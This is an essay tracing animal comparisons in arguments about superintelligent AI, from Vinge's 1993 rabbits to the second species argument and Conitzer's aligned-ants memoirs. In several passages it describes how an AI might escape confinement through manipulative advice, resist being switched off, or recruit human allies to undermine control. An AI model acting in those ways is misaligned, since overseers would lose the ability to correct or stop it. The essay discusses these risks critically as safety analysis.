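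### Vinge's rabbits, robins and chimpanzees

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, disagreed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he wrote for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

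Vinge called the event a *singularity*, meaning a point beyond which our existing models of the world no longer apply. His best analogy for it was the evolutionary past, and like Butler and Turing, he compared rates of change. Animals can solve problems, but often no faster than natural selection does over many generations. Humans can imagine and compare the results of several actions, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would leave our past as far behind as we have left the lower animals.

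Vinge then used animals for a different purpose, to make an argument about control. He thought that Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. A machine of Good's kind would not be humanity's tool, Vinge wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Good had hoped for a docile machine, and Vinge was saying that experience gives us no reason to expect one, because less intelligent creatures don't use more intelligent ones as tools.

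As evidence, Vinge's rabbit comparison has the same weakness as the anthill comparison, because rabbits played no part in making humans. Less intelligent creatures can also sometimes get more intelligent ones to work for them. A baby can get two adults to look after it all night, and a cat can get nearly as much care. The adults aren't exactly the baby's tools, but they serve its interests because they care about it. In 1959, Good had proposed giving machines a similar aim.

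Vinge's warning doesn't rely on the rabbit comparison. He also considers two ways of keeping a superhuman machine safe, both from the work of the engineer Eric Drexler. The first is to confine the machine physically. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do a year's thinking in about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years of his own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

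The other way is to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so people competing with one another would prefer the dangerous version. He thought bans would fail for a similar reason, since any country that obeyed one would expect somebody else to build such a machine first. In 1998, Good gave the same reason for his pessimism.

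The argument about confinement is better than the sentence about rabbits. It uses no animals, and its prisoner is an ordinary human being who thinks very fast. A critic can still attack the argument, for example by denying that the masters must act on the prisoner's advice, but can't dismiss it by pointing out how rabbits differ from people.

### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge called a mind of this kind *weakly superhuman*, because it would be better than a human mind only in speed. A *strongly superhuman* mind would think in ways that a human mind couldn't reach by going faster. To explain the difference, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously, and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever give it human insight.

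Vinge doesn't expect that speeding up a dog's mind would give it human insight. A faster dog would react sooner, but it still wouldn't understand a mortgage. If he is right, extra time can't make up for some differences between minds. Vinge uses the dog to represent a mind with a limit on what it can understand, whereas Shannon had used it to represent a less capable companion. The thought experiment suggests that there could be ideas no human would grasp even after a thousand years of explanation. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence was about "weak superhumanity", meaning minds like ours that run faster.

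The dog example is a poor test of what more time could do for a human mind, because dogs can't write anything down or teach each other mathematics. People can, and a thousand years of human effort has produced many new insights. A group of very fast human minds might also work out how to build a different sort of mind, and so get from the weak kind to the strong kind. Vinge comes close to this point himself when he adds that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result.

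The thought experiment also can't show that anything exceeds human understanding as far as human understanding exceeds a dog's. Vinge admitted it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. Later pictures of a scale running from ants through humans and upwards include plenty of room above us without showing that it exists.

Vinge was vaguer about what would become of humans. Physical extinction was one possibility, but he thought it might not be the scariest. He told readers to think of "the different ways we relate to animals", and said that some of the cruder physical abuses were implausible. He then imagined minds of roughly human ability doing menial jobs inside larger systems. Some might do nothing but process signals, and would be more like whales than humans. Others might be very human-like, but so dedicated to one task that people today would put them in a mental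 hospital. These creatures need not descend from us, but Vinge thought they might be the nearest thing to humans left.

Vinge saw some hope in what he called Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing the rule in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had stated it, and he asked readers for help in his list of sources. He said most of his friends didn't believe in the rule, because it is hard to say what a superior would gain by following it. Our kindness to cows would not make a superintelligence any kinder to us. Vinge suggested only that if humans could follow the rule, this might be some indication of how plausible such kindness is. On that view, our mixed record with animals is a small piece of evidence about how powerful minds behave.

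Vinge's animal comparisons, like Shannon's quotation, have changed in retelling. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* summarises the 1993 essay by saying that the new era would be as unknowable to us as our civilisation is to a goldfish. The essay doesn't mention a goldfish, although the comparison captures the idea of incomprehension quite well.

### Moravec's marsupials and Kaczynski's domestic animals

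In April 2000 *Wired* magazine brought several such warnings to a wider audience by publishing *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had become alarmed after a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The essay quotes at length from two writers who compared people with animals.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, claimed that biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. South America was once full of marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When a land bridge joined it to North America, placental mammals moved south and eliminated almost all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec expected robots to do the same to people in a completely free market. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and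 space, driving their prices so high that humans couldn't afford to live.

Moravec used animals as evidence much more plainly than Vinge did. His argument depends on the rule about superior competitors being true, but it doesn't require hostility or a vast gap in intelligence, since his northern mammals had only "slightly more effective" bodies and nervous systems. The record is less tidy than he made it sound, because many species of opossum still live in South America and one has spread north as far as Canada. Moravec also noted that people, unlike marsupials, have governments that can levy taxes. He thought a state might use taxes to support humans in style for a long while on what robots produced. This protection lasts only as long as people can make the robots or their owners pay.

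The other writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. Joy first read the passage in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which names its author only on the next page. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning. He showed the passage to friends and watched their reactions when they learned who wrote it. In *Quote quiz drifting into dependence*, a forum user later tried something similar, replacing "machines" with "AI".

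Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases. In the first, the machines make their own decisions. Without ever choosing to hand over power, people let machines decide more and more because the results are better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Minsky had described the same danger to *Life* in 1970.

Kaczynski compares people to animals in the second case, where humans keep control of the machines. A tiny elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. If its members are ruthless, they may exterminate everyone else. If they are kind, they look after people's health, give them wholesome hobbies and treat anyone who is dissatisfied. Kaczynski writes that such people might be happy but would not be free, and would have "the status of domestic animals".

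The keepers here are humans who differ from the people they keep in controlling the machines, not in being more intelligent. A machine that obeyed its owners perfectly would therefore do nothing to prevent this outcome. Writers who quote the phrase as a warning about superintelligent AI taking control are misusing it, because that warning is in the other half of the passage.

Joy also discussed his worries over dinner with Danny Hillis, a computer designer he greatly respected. Hillis responded calmly to Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots, telling Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. The treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* had also predicted that people would get used to the machines, but gave this as the reason to stop them.

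## Pictures of an intelligence scale from ant to human and beyond, 1996–2026

Vernor Vinge asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. Later writers instead drew an *intelligence scale*, a picture that ranks animals, humans and AI on one line or staircase, usually with a lot of room above humans. The best-known versions look similar, but the people who drew them were measuring different things.

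### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, describes two lines he often drew in lectures. The first is the scale of intelligence as people know it from everyday life, running from the village idiot to Albert Einstein. On the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left-hand end, and the line continues to the right.

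Yudkowsky argues that we mistake the human range of intelligence for the whole range because we deal socially only with other humans. On the second line, he sets distances by differences in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps differ by a few minor genetic adjustments. He thinks the chimpanzee is much further from either man, and that it couldn't tell which of them was Einstein.

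One reader objected, in the comments collected under *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, that mice have those three brain parts too. By that measure, the mouse would also be very close to Einstein on the line, and we couldn't use the line to explain why only Einstein did physics. Small changes in a brain's design can evidently make a large difference to what it can do, so Einstein's abilities may not be close to the village idiot's even if their brains are very similar.

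The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to having read science fiction about planet-sized computers since he was twelve, though he admitted that fiction isn't evidence. But Hofstadter may have been thinking of achievement, in which case his objection was reasonable.

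Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect that there is room to the right of humans on the scale. He says human brains evolved for chasing deer and arguing over who gets the meat, and need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. This is good evidence that brains are far from the best possible at arithmetic, which pocket calculators have long done better than people, but it is weaker evidence about physics or politics.

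### Mice, skyscrapers and a chicken

Nick Bostrom used the same pair, the village idiot and Einstein, in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Kris Yotam's wiki, Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's warning that AI might *seem* to make a sudden jump because people think of the two as opposite extremes of intelligence. This made the picture a forecast about timing, in which an observer might watch AI stay below the village idiot for decades and then be astonished at how soon it passed Einstein.

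Bostrom showed both lines in a 2015 TED talk. In Amara's transcript, AI starts at zero intelligence and perhaps reaches the level of a mouse after many years of really hard work. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that Bostrom advised, introduced the passage as a description of how hard each level would be to reach. So his line measures engineering effort, and the mouse can be far from zero because mouse-level AI is hard to build, even if a mouse is not very intelligent.

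Brains with similar designs need not take similar effort to build. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil telling him that each further level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity. If Kurzweil is right, equal steps in ability would lie further and further apart on a line that measures effort. Progress might still look steady if effort also grew exponentially, but the drawing doesn't show whether it will.

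The blogger Tim Urban brought the idea to a much larger audience with *The AI Revolution*, a two-part essay that he began publishing in January 2015. The second part pictures levels of intelligence as a staircase. In a passage copied in Toph's Notes, Urban explains that a chimpanzee thinks a skyscraper is part of nature. It can't build one or even realise that anyone could. Urban attributes this to a small difference in the quality of intelligence. He says a machine only two steps above us would do things we could never understand, even if it tried to explain them, and one near the top would be to us as we are to ants.

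Each of Urban's steps therefore marks a limit on what one mind can explain to another, a much stronger claim than Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's. The chimpanzee example supports one such limit, which our ancestors perhaps crossed through language, but it doesn't show that there is another above us.

Urban also used the village idiot and Einstein to explain how an AI might undergo what I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. In the passage quoted by Kottke (2015) in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, an AI at the village idiot's level improves itself until it reaches Einstein's level, and its greater intelligence then lets it make bigger leaps.

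The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang objected that people with an IQ of 160 have never managed to raise anyone else's from 70 to 100. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel quotes this argument in *Superintelligence is a free lunch* and calls it relatively simplistic, although he shares Chiang's doubts about superintelligence. Very clever people have never been able to copy a brain, edit it and test a thousand versions, as engineers do with software. Still, Chiang's example suggests that a mind needs more than cleverness to improve another mind.

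Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and philosopher, gave his version of the scale in a 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*. In Digitalcast's transcript, his spectrum runs from the mathematician John von Neumann through "you and me" to a chicken. He adds that it very probably extends much further than we currently conceive. Harris picked von Neumann because he had impressed the greatest mathematicians and physicists of his time. Peers' impressions are a reasonable way to compare people, but they can't be used to place a chicken on the same scale.

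Hofstadter returned to the subject in a podcast interview posted in June 2023. He said that AI might make humanity a very small phenomenon beside something as incomprehensible to us "as we are to cockroaches", according to the transcript in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. He found the thought terrifying and said it came to him every day. The Decoder reports that he had never believed a neural network that works only forward could think deeply, and now considered that view naive. His change of mind was about machines, so he could still have held that Einstein belonged far to the right of the village idiot, as long as AI might end up much further along.

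### Three minds and two measures

The script in *RA x ControlAI video*, made with the campaign group ControlAI, turns the scale into a graph of progress over time and extends the line until machines "tower above us the way we tower above ants". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that such a graph needs a quantity on its vertical axis. If intelligence can't be put in a single order from less to more, it can't be the quantity that is growing exponentially.

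Even if we agreed on the order of the ant, the chimpanzee, the human and the machine, we still wouldn't know how far apart they are, so the height of a step in the pictures means nothing until somebody says what it measures. Someone who knows only that three runners came first, second and third can't say whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. In the same way, we could number the ant, the chimpanzee, the human and the machine 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, and the ranking would be the same.

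The order can also change with the measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine scoring a system on many types of task, weighting each type and combining the results into one number. They argue that for any such measure there is another, about as plausible, that would give a very different answer. In this example, with invented scores out of 100, measure X weights recall at 70% and new problems at 30%, while measure Y swaps the weights.

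| Mind | Recall | New problems | Measure X | Measure Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30 | 90 | 48 | 72 |
| Chimpanzee | 20 | 60 | 32 | 48 |
| Computer program | 100 | 20 | 76 | 44 |

Measure X ranks the program first, then the person, then the chimpanzee. Measure Y ranks the person first and the program last, although none of the three minds has changed. The gap between the person and the chimpanzee also grows, from 16 points on Measure X to 24 on Measure Y.

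The choice between X and Y resembles a real disagreement. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) found others in his field wavering between defining intelligence as success at specific tasks and defining it as the ability to adapt to unfamiliar ones. A chess program can play very well but adapt badly. Researchers can give good reasons for caring more about adaptability, but those reasons depend on what they want to know about a system.

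The person does score higher than the chimpanzee in both columns, though, so she ranks higher on any measure that gives positive weight to at least one ability and negative weight to neither. A machine that scored 100 in both columns would rank above all three on any measure that gave positive weight to both. The example therefore doesn't rule out superintelligence, but it does show that the size of the gap can't be read from a drawing.

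### Squirrels and centre fielders

Kelly takes the objection further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He says that because intelligence is not a single dimension, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He invites readers to rank an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel, a blue whale and other animals from least to most intelligent, and says science has no such ranking. He says a squirrel can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years.

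Kelly traces the mistake to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. He argues that every species alive today has been evolving for equally long, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. That is a fair objection to the ladder, but species that have been evolving for equally long can still differ in ability, as eagles and moles do in eyesight.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, and is therefore a better centre fielder by any sensible weighting of the skills. Felten argued that one mind could be more intelligent than another in the same way.

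A commenter on Felten's post replied that we know the component skills of a centre fielder and can measure them, but can't do the same for intelligence. This makes it hard to declare that a machine has surpassed us on every dimension, since nobody has a complete list. It is less of a problem for the warning about superintelligent AI, because people could lose badly to a machine that beat them at science, strategy and persuasion even if nobody had completed the list.

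Kelly also doubts that a machine could be best at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, none very well. In a later essay, *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves*, he predicts that people will complain of AIs that are geniuses in some things and idiots in others. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that Kelly and Hoel rely on constraints that apply to evolved brains but need not apply to machines. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy from a few meals a day, but an AI company can add another building full of computers. It can also connect a general system to specialised programs, which makes the system more like a toolbox than a Swiss army knife.

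Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that what a mind can achieve depends on its setting. People get very little done in the deep sea or in interstellar space. They can't talk to dolphins by echolocation, and might seem unintelligent by a dolphin's standards. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy to treat intelligence as something pure, separate from an agent's limitations, biases and goals. Human learning, for example, relies on curiosity and on watching where other people look. Both points make it doubtful that intelligence is a single substance of which ants have a little and machines might have a lot. But the settings that matter for the warning are places like laboratories, markets and computer networks, and people are building AI to work in them.

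The AI systems of 2026 don't fit well on a single line. In February, Chilson and Schwitzgebel noted that language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, but that AI systems still struggled to interpret everyday scenes reliably and to perform tasks requiring manual dexterity. In September, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) also reported the view that no single scale compares machine intelligence with ours. Mitchell argued in *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, August 2026) that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. Some researchers have borrowed methods from animal psychology. Radiolab (2025) described the "Animal-AI Olympics", in which AI agents attempt tests designed to measure how well a mouse can solve problems.

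AI's weak spots change over time, so the unevenness may not last in its present form. When Urban gave a talk at the Wharton business school, Knowledge at Wharton asked why a computer that calculates astronomically faster than people couldn't recognise the letter B in a fancy font. Phones now read such letters easily. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from us. Felten expected machines to pass us gradually, on one dimension after another. If he is right, AI won't reach the human step on any particular day, but it could still end up above us on nearly every dimension.

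### Whether there is a step above us

Urban's staircase depends on there being thoughts that people can't follow. A machine could outdo people at everything without having any such thoughts, and the physicist David Deutsch denies that they exist. He holds that human understanding is universal, so people can in time understand anything that can be understood, while chimpanzees can't. If he is right, the staircase has only one great step, and humans are already on it.

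The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer discusses a similar possibility in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025). A machine might understand every topic at a level that a very talented person could only just reach in one topic after a lifetime of study. People would be clearly inferior to it, but with enough effort and help they could still contribute usefully to decisions.

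Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding. He mentions quantum physics, which people still have no good intuition for a century after its discovery. This is fairly weak evidence, since physicists calculate successfully with the theory and engineers build lasers with it. He is more persuasive when he doubts that humans have already reached a maximum. Our species appeared only recently, and it would be quite a coincidence if evolution had stopped at the limit.

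Kelly asks why humans couldn't be the limit of intelligence, given that no physical quantity seems to be infinite. But a finite limit can still be a long way off, as the speed of light is for a horse.

Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand in principle, while the warnings are about what they could manage in the time available. Kelly draws the same distinction about computers. In theory, all computers of a certain kind can do the same calculations, given unlimited memory and time. No real computer has either, and he observes that the difference can be a matter of life and death. He uses the point to argue that silicon minds won't think like ours, but it also applies to people trying to keep up with them.

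Suppose an AI is on the same step of the scale as a competent engineer but thinks a hundred times as fast, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. In one day the copies do a million engineer-days of thinking, or about 2,700 years' worth. A human engineer could understand any page of the result but wouldn't live long enough to read most of it. Kelly's list of possible minds includes one like ours but faster, and another that can make many exact copies of itself.

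The figure of 2,700 years overstates what the copies would achieve, because they might duplicate one another's work and many tasks can't be divided into 10,000 parts. Kelly also warns against "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. No amount of thought will reveal how cells age without experiments, which can go only as fast as the cells do. The copies' advantage would be largest in work that needs little waiting, such as mathematics and programming.

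The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that modern people have much the same brains as their pre-technological ancestors, yet are in a sense superintelligent compared with them because of what they know and have built. Perhaps, then, people can become more capable along with AI by using it. Time is again the difficulty, because a manager with 10,000 very fast assistants has to either make them wait while she reads their reports or sign the reports unread.

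Conitzer also describes an AI that is far better than people in speed, scale or engineering but worse in other respects, and so would have no proper place on the staircase. It might never produce a truly new scientific theory, and might be unable to keep itself running for more than a year, but could still release an organism that kills everyone. He finds such an AI more realistic than one that is only slightly better than people on every topic.

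### Conitzer's ants

In most of his chapter, Conitzer supposes that the gap is as large as the one between humans and ants. He thinks a superintelligence would be hard to instruct because it would have options that people could not imagine. No human can give an example of such an option, so he puts humans in the machine's place. In his thought experiment, ants have somehow *aligned* humans, meaning that the humans do what the ants want, as the ants understand it. Seven short memoirs by these humans describe how this might turn out.

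In the first, the humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear any anteater that comes near. They are devoted to this work and have never studied anything else, so when a disease starts killing the ants, they keep building bridges.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and killing anteaters gives them deep satisfaction. So they cover much of the land with anteater farms and drop the anteaters next to ant colonies to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer contrasts their situation with the well-known story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Readers of that story can see the problem as soon as they hear the instruction, while the ants would never find out what had gone wrong.

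Tighter rules prevent the farms but also rule out most of the help. Humans who are only allowed to give the ants information can tell them where food is, but can't explain infectious disease. If humans are only allowed to do things the ants would recognise, they can steer a sick ant away from the colony, but can't develop a drug against the fungus that is killing it.

Looser rules lead to stranger outcomes. In the sixth memoir, the humans fill Mars with laboratories and expand through the galaxy to keep the ants safe, while the ants stay on Earth in unaltered anthills because the Ant Hill is sacred. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what ants would want if they understood physics, and has engineers accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that understood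 physics would have to be very different from real ants.

Conitzer supposes that the ants can control human motives, so the usual objection to ant comparisons, that ants didn't make us, has little force here. He asks what the ants should do with that control and doesn't predict how a real AI would behave. He also suspects that many people who work on alignment have a less capable AI in mind, for which their methods may be sensible.

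Another difference between ants and people does matter, which is that people can forbid a result without listing every way to cause it. A law against murder covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, and a rule against increasing the number of anteaters would have covered the farms. Ants can't make general rules, so Conitzer's memoirs may exaggerate how helpless we would be. But a general rule still has to name the harm in terms its makers understand. If the ants could make rules, they could perhaps have named anteaters, but they had no way to name the fungus.

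## Gorillas, chimpanzees and the second species argument, 2008–2026

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky placed a chimpanzee on a scale of intelligence to show how little humans differ from one another. Other writers focused more on what has happened to the apes. Gorillas and chimpanzees are much stronger than people, but their survival in the wild now depends largely on human decisions.

Near the beginning of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a superintelligence. An ape illustrates loss of control better than an ant does because its brain is much more like ours. If a fairly modest difference gave people this much power over gorillas, a machine might not need to be far more intelligent than us to gain the same power over people.

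A creature under another's control may still be treated well. Gorillas have no say in how humans treat them. Poachers kill them and farmers clear their forests, but governments also pay rangers to guard them.

### The chimpanzees and the off switch

In his 2015 TED talk, Bostrom responded to the common suggestion that people could just switch off a dangerous AI. He asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals hadn't "flicked the off switch to humanity", since they certainly had reasons to. Humans do have an off switch, he said, and made a choking noise. But he argued that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this than we are. The passage is quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace.

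This is doubtful as history. Humans didn't have to defeat any chimpanzee plans against them, because chimpanzees never made any. But people can think of an off switch, and build and test it before they build the machine. Neanderthals are a closer match for people facing AI, since their brains were about as large as ours and they could presumably have recognised humans as rivals. However, researchers still disagree about why Neanderthals died out, and many people today carry some of their DNA, so the two groups weren't always enemies.

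Bostrom's explanation doesn't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees, though. A system that can predict an attempt to switch it off may be able to prevent the attempt. It would have a reason to do so if it had almost any goal it couldn't achieve while switched off, which is the instrumental convergence thesis again.

### Russell's gorilla problem

Stuart Russell named the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). AI Impacts quotes his description of it as the problem of whether humans can maintain "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Supremacy means being the most powerful species, and autonomy means running one's own life. A wild gorilla in a well-guarded reserve has no supremacy but still decides where to sleep and what to eat. A gorilla in a zoo has lost most of its autonomy as well. Edoardo Campanella, a senior fellow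 at Harvard's Kennedy School, argued in a 2024 Taipei Times column that people should care more about keeping their autonomy than their supremacy.

Campanella explains the name. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the lineage that led to humans. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans now dominate the world. Campanella says humans risk creating something that will outsmart them in turn, "not by accident, but by design".

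Russell also proposed a way for humans to avoid the gorillas' position, which Campanella summarises as three principles. A machine should aim only to achieve human objectives and place no value on its own existence, it should never be certain what those objectives are, and it should learn about them from how people behave. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their trying to do so would be evidence that it had misunderstood what they wanted.

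The gorillas' ancestors had no opportunity to give humans motives like these. So Russell's comparison is best read as a reason to design machines differently, rather than a claim that people are bound to lose. But his solution is difficult to carry out, because people often act against their own interests and a machine that learns from their behaviour has to work out which behaviour to discount. Campanella gives the example of a serial killer, whose choices the machine should treat as an anomaly, although killing in self-defence may sometimes be necessary.

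### The argument in premises

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave a more careful version in 2020, which AI Impacts also quotes. He argued that AIs will eventually become better than people at the kinds of tasks that keep people in control. He wrote that if the AIs don't want to obey us, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and could lose the ability to create a worthwhile future.

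The AI Impacts page turns this line of thought into the *second species argument*. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. Therefore, if a "species" with better cognitive abilities than ours comes along, people will no longer control the future, and most of the future's value will be lost.
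3. AI will become that species.

Premises 2 and 3 are enough to conclude that humans will lose control and that the future will lose most of its value. The claim about animals only supports premise 2. That support is an analogy, although the word "therefore" makes it look like a deduction, and someone could accept all the claims about gorillas and still reject that step.

Ngo's version is easier to defend because it is limited to AIs that don't want to obey and to what "might" happen. Ngo also specifies which abilities matter. AI Impacts itself points out that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term. Calculators, for example, are better than any person at sums but don't dominate people.

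### Whether intelligence put humans on top

Connor Leahy, an AI safety researcher, defended the claim about human dominance on the podcast Clearer Thinking. "Humans go to the moon, chimps don't," he said, arguing that intelligence made humans powerful by letting them build technology and take control of their environment.

AI Impacts replies that intelligence doesn't seem to bring dominance among animals in general. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is hard to say in what sense elephants have dominated moths. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes the same objection with chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees don't reshape the forest for their own purposes, and leopards quite often kill them. The post's author, who admits to not being an expert, concludes that people who compare AI with humans and chimpanzees are relying on a sample of one.

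These examples are good evidence against a general rule that the cleverer species wins. They leave open a narrower claim, that a species above some threshold of ability gains power over all those below it. Humans would be above the threshold, and elephants, chimpanzees and leopards below. This raises the questions of what the threshold is and whether there is another one between humans and a superintelligence. Commenters on the post suggested several candidates for the threshold humans crossed, including weapons, food storage and the ability to pass on knowledge. The author considered it an open question whether AI would cross another.

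The suggestion about passing on knowledge leads to a more serious objection, that human dominance may come from culture rather than individual intelligence. Most people can learn arithmetic, but few could have invented Arabic numerals. One commenter, who has a physics degree, admits to not knowing how to make bronze or stone tools. The commenter recommends the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived well, and isolated societies that forgot how to make complex things such as boats once their populations became too small. According to the commenter, Henrich also reports that chimpanzees beat humans on some tests of working memory.

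Bostrom began his 2015 talk by calling humans "recently arrived guests on this planet", according to Amara's transcript. Most of what makes us powerful is even more recent. Another commenter on the forum post dates our species to about 200,000 years ago, farming to 12,000 years ago and writing to perhaps 5,000 years ago. On those figures, people with brains much like ours lived without farming for 94% of human history. A third commenter quotes the writer David Chapman as saying that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees.

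Chapman probably exaggerates. Hunter-gatherers had reached Australia and the Americas before anyone farmed, and they may well have helped wipe out many of the large animals there. They also depended on skills such as cooking and grinding food, which each generation had to learn from the last. But these skills support the point that culture matters, because no individual could have worked them all out alone.

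Even if the objection is right, AI may not be any safer. A language model takes in far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, as one commenter observes, whereas someone can copy an AI in minutes, and the copy doesn't lose its knowledge by growing old and dying. If accumulated knowledge gave humans power over chimpanzees, these advantages are worrying. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* restates the argument and attributes human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities", which partly answers the objection.

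The post's author replied that chimpanzees accumulate very little knowledge and humans accumulate a great deal, whereas AI would only do more of what humans already do, which may not be nearly as large a change. Another commenter thought the gap could become large enough once greater speed was added to AI's other advantages. The commenter imagined being awake for only one day each month while everyone else carried on as normal. After a few months, the sleeper would be completely lost, despite being as intelligent as everyone else.

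Another difference from the case of the apes is that people and AI start with the same knowledge, because AI learned it from people. A commenter doubts that the same programs and computers would have achieved much in 1950, without the internet to train on. Whether people could keep up would depend on how quickly AI adds to this shared knowledge and whether people can still understand what it adds.

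### Whether the more intelligent side wins

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a more cautious claim about nature at a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he said there are "not many examples" of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones. He compared human supervision of a superintelligence to asking a five-year-old to supervise an extremely tough adult.

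But even if the less intelligent seldom control the more intelligent, they can often resist being controlled. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and critic of the technology industry, gave examples in a 2016 talk. In one, Stephen Hawking tries to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking might understand the cat very well, but he couldn't talk it into going in, and his intelligence wouldn't help him lift it. Cegłowski thought an AI on a server would be in a similar position, because it would have to persuade people to act for it.

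Cegłowski's other example was the emus of Western Australia. In 1932 soldiers with machine guns set out to cull them because they were damaging farmers' crops. The birds scattered into small groups and were hard to hit, and the army eventually withdrew.

These are fair warnings against assuming that intelligence can get anything done, but they are weaker evidence about who ends up in control. Most cats do get to the vet, and their owners may have them neutered. Emus didn't take over Australia after the soldiers left, and farmers later turned to bounties and fences. An AI would also be able to recruit help with physical tasks in a way that Hawking couldn't with his cat. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that a system trying to undermine human control could "recruit human allies" or set people with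 conflicting goals against one another.

A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* questions whether such contests are about winning at all. In many conflicts both sides do better if they avoid a fight. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price (1973) studied this with a model called the *Hawk-Dove game*. Suppose two animals want some food worth 4 points, and losing a fight costs 10. A "hawk" always fights for the food, and a "dove" backs down from hawks but shares with other doves. The payoffs are as follows:

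- Two hawks fight, and each wins half the time, so each gets an average of (4 − 10)/2 = −3.
- A hawk that meets a dove gets 4, and the dove gets 0.
- Two doves get 2 each.

If a proportion *p* of the animals are hawks, a hawk gets 4 − 7*p* on average and a dove gets 2 − 2*p*. These averages are equal when *p* is 0.4, so the population settles at 40% hawks and 60% doves.

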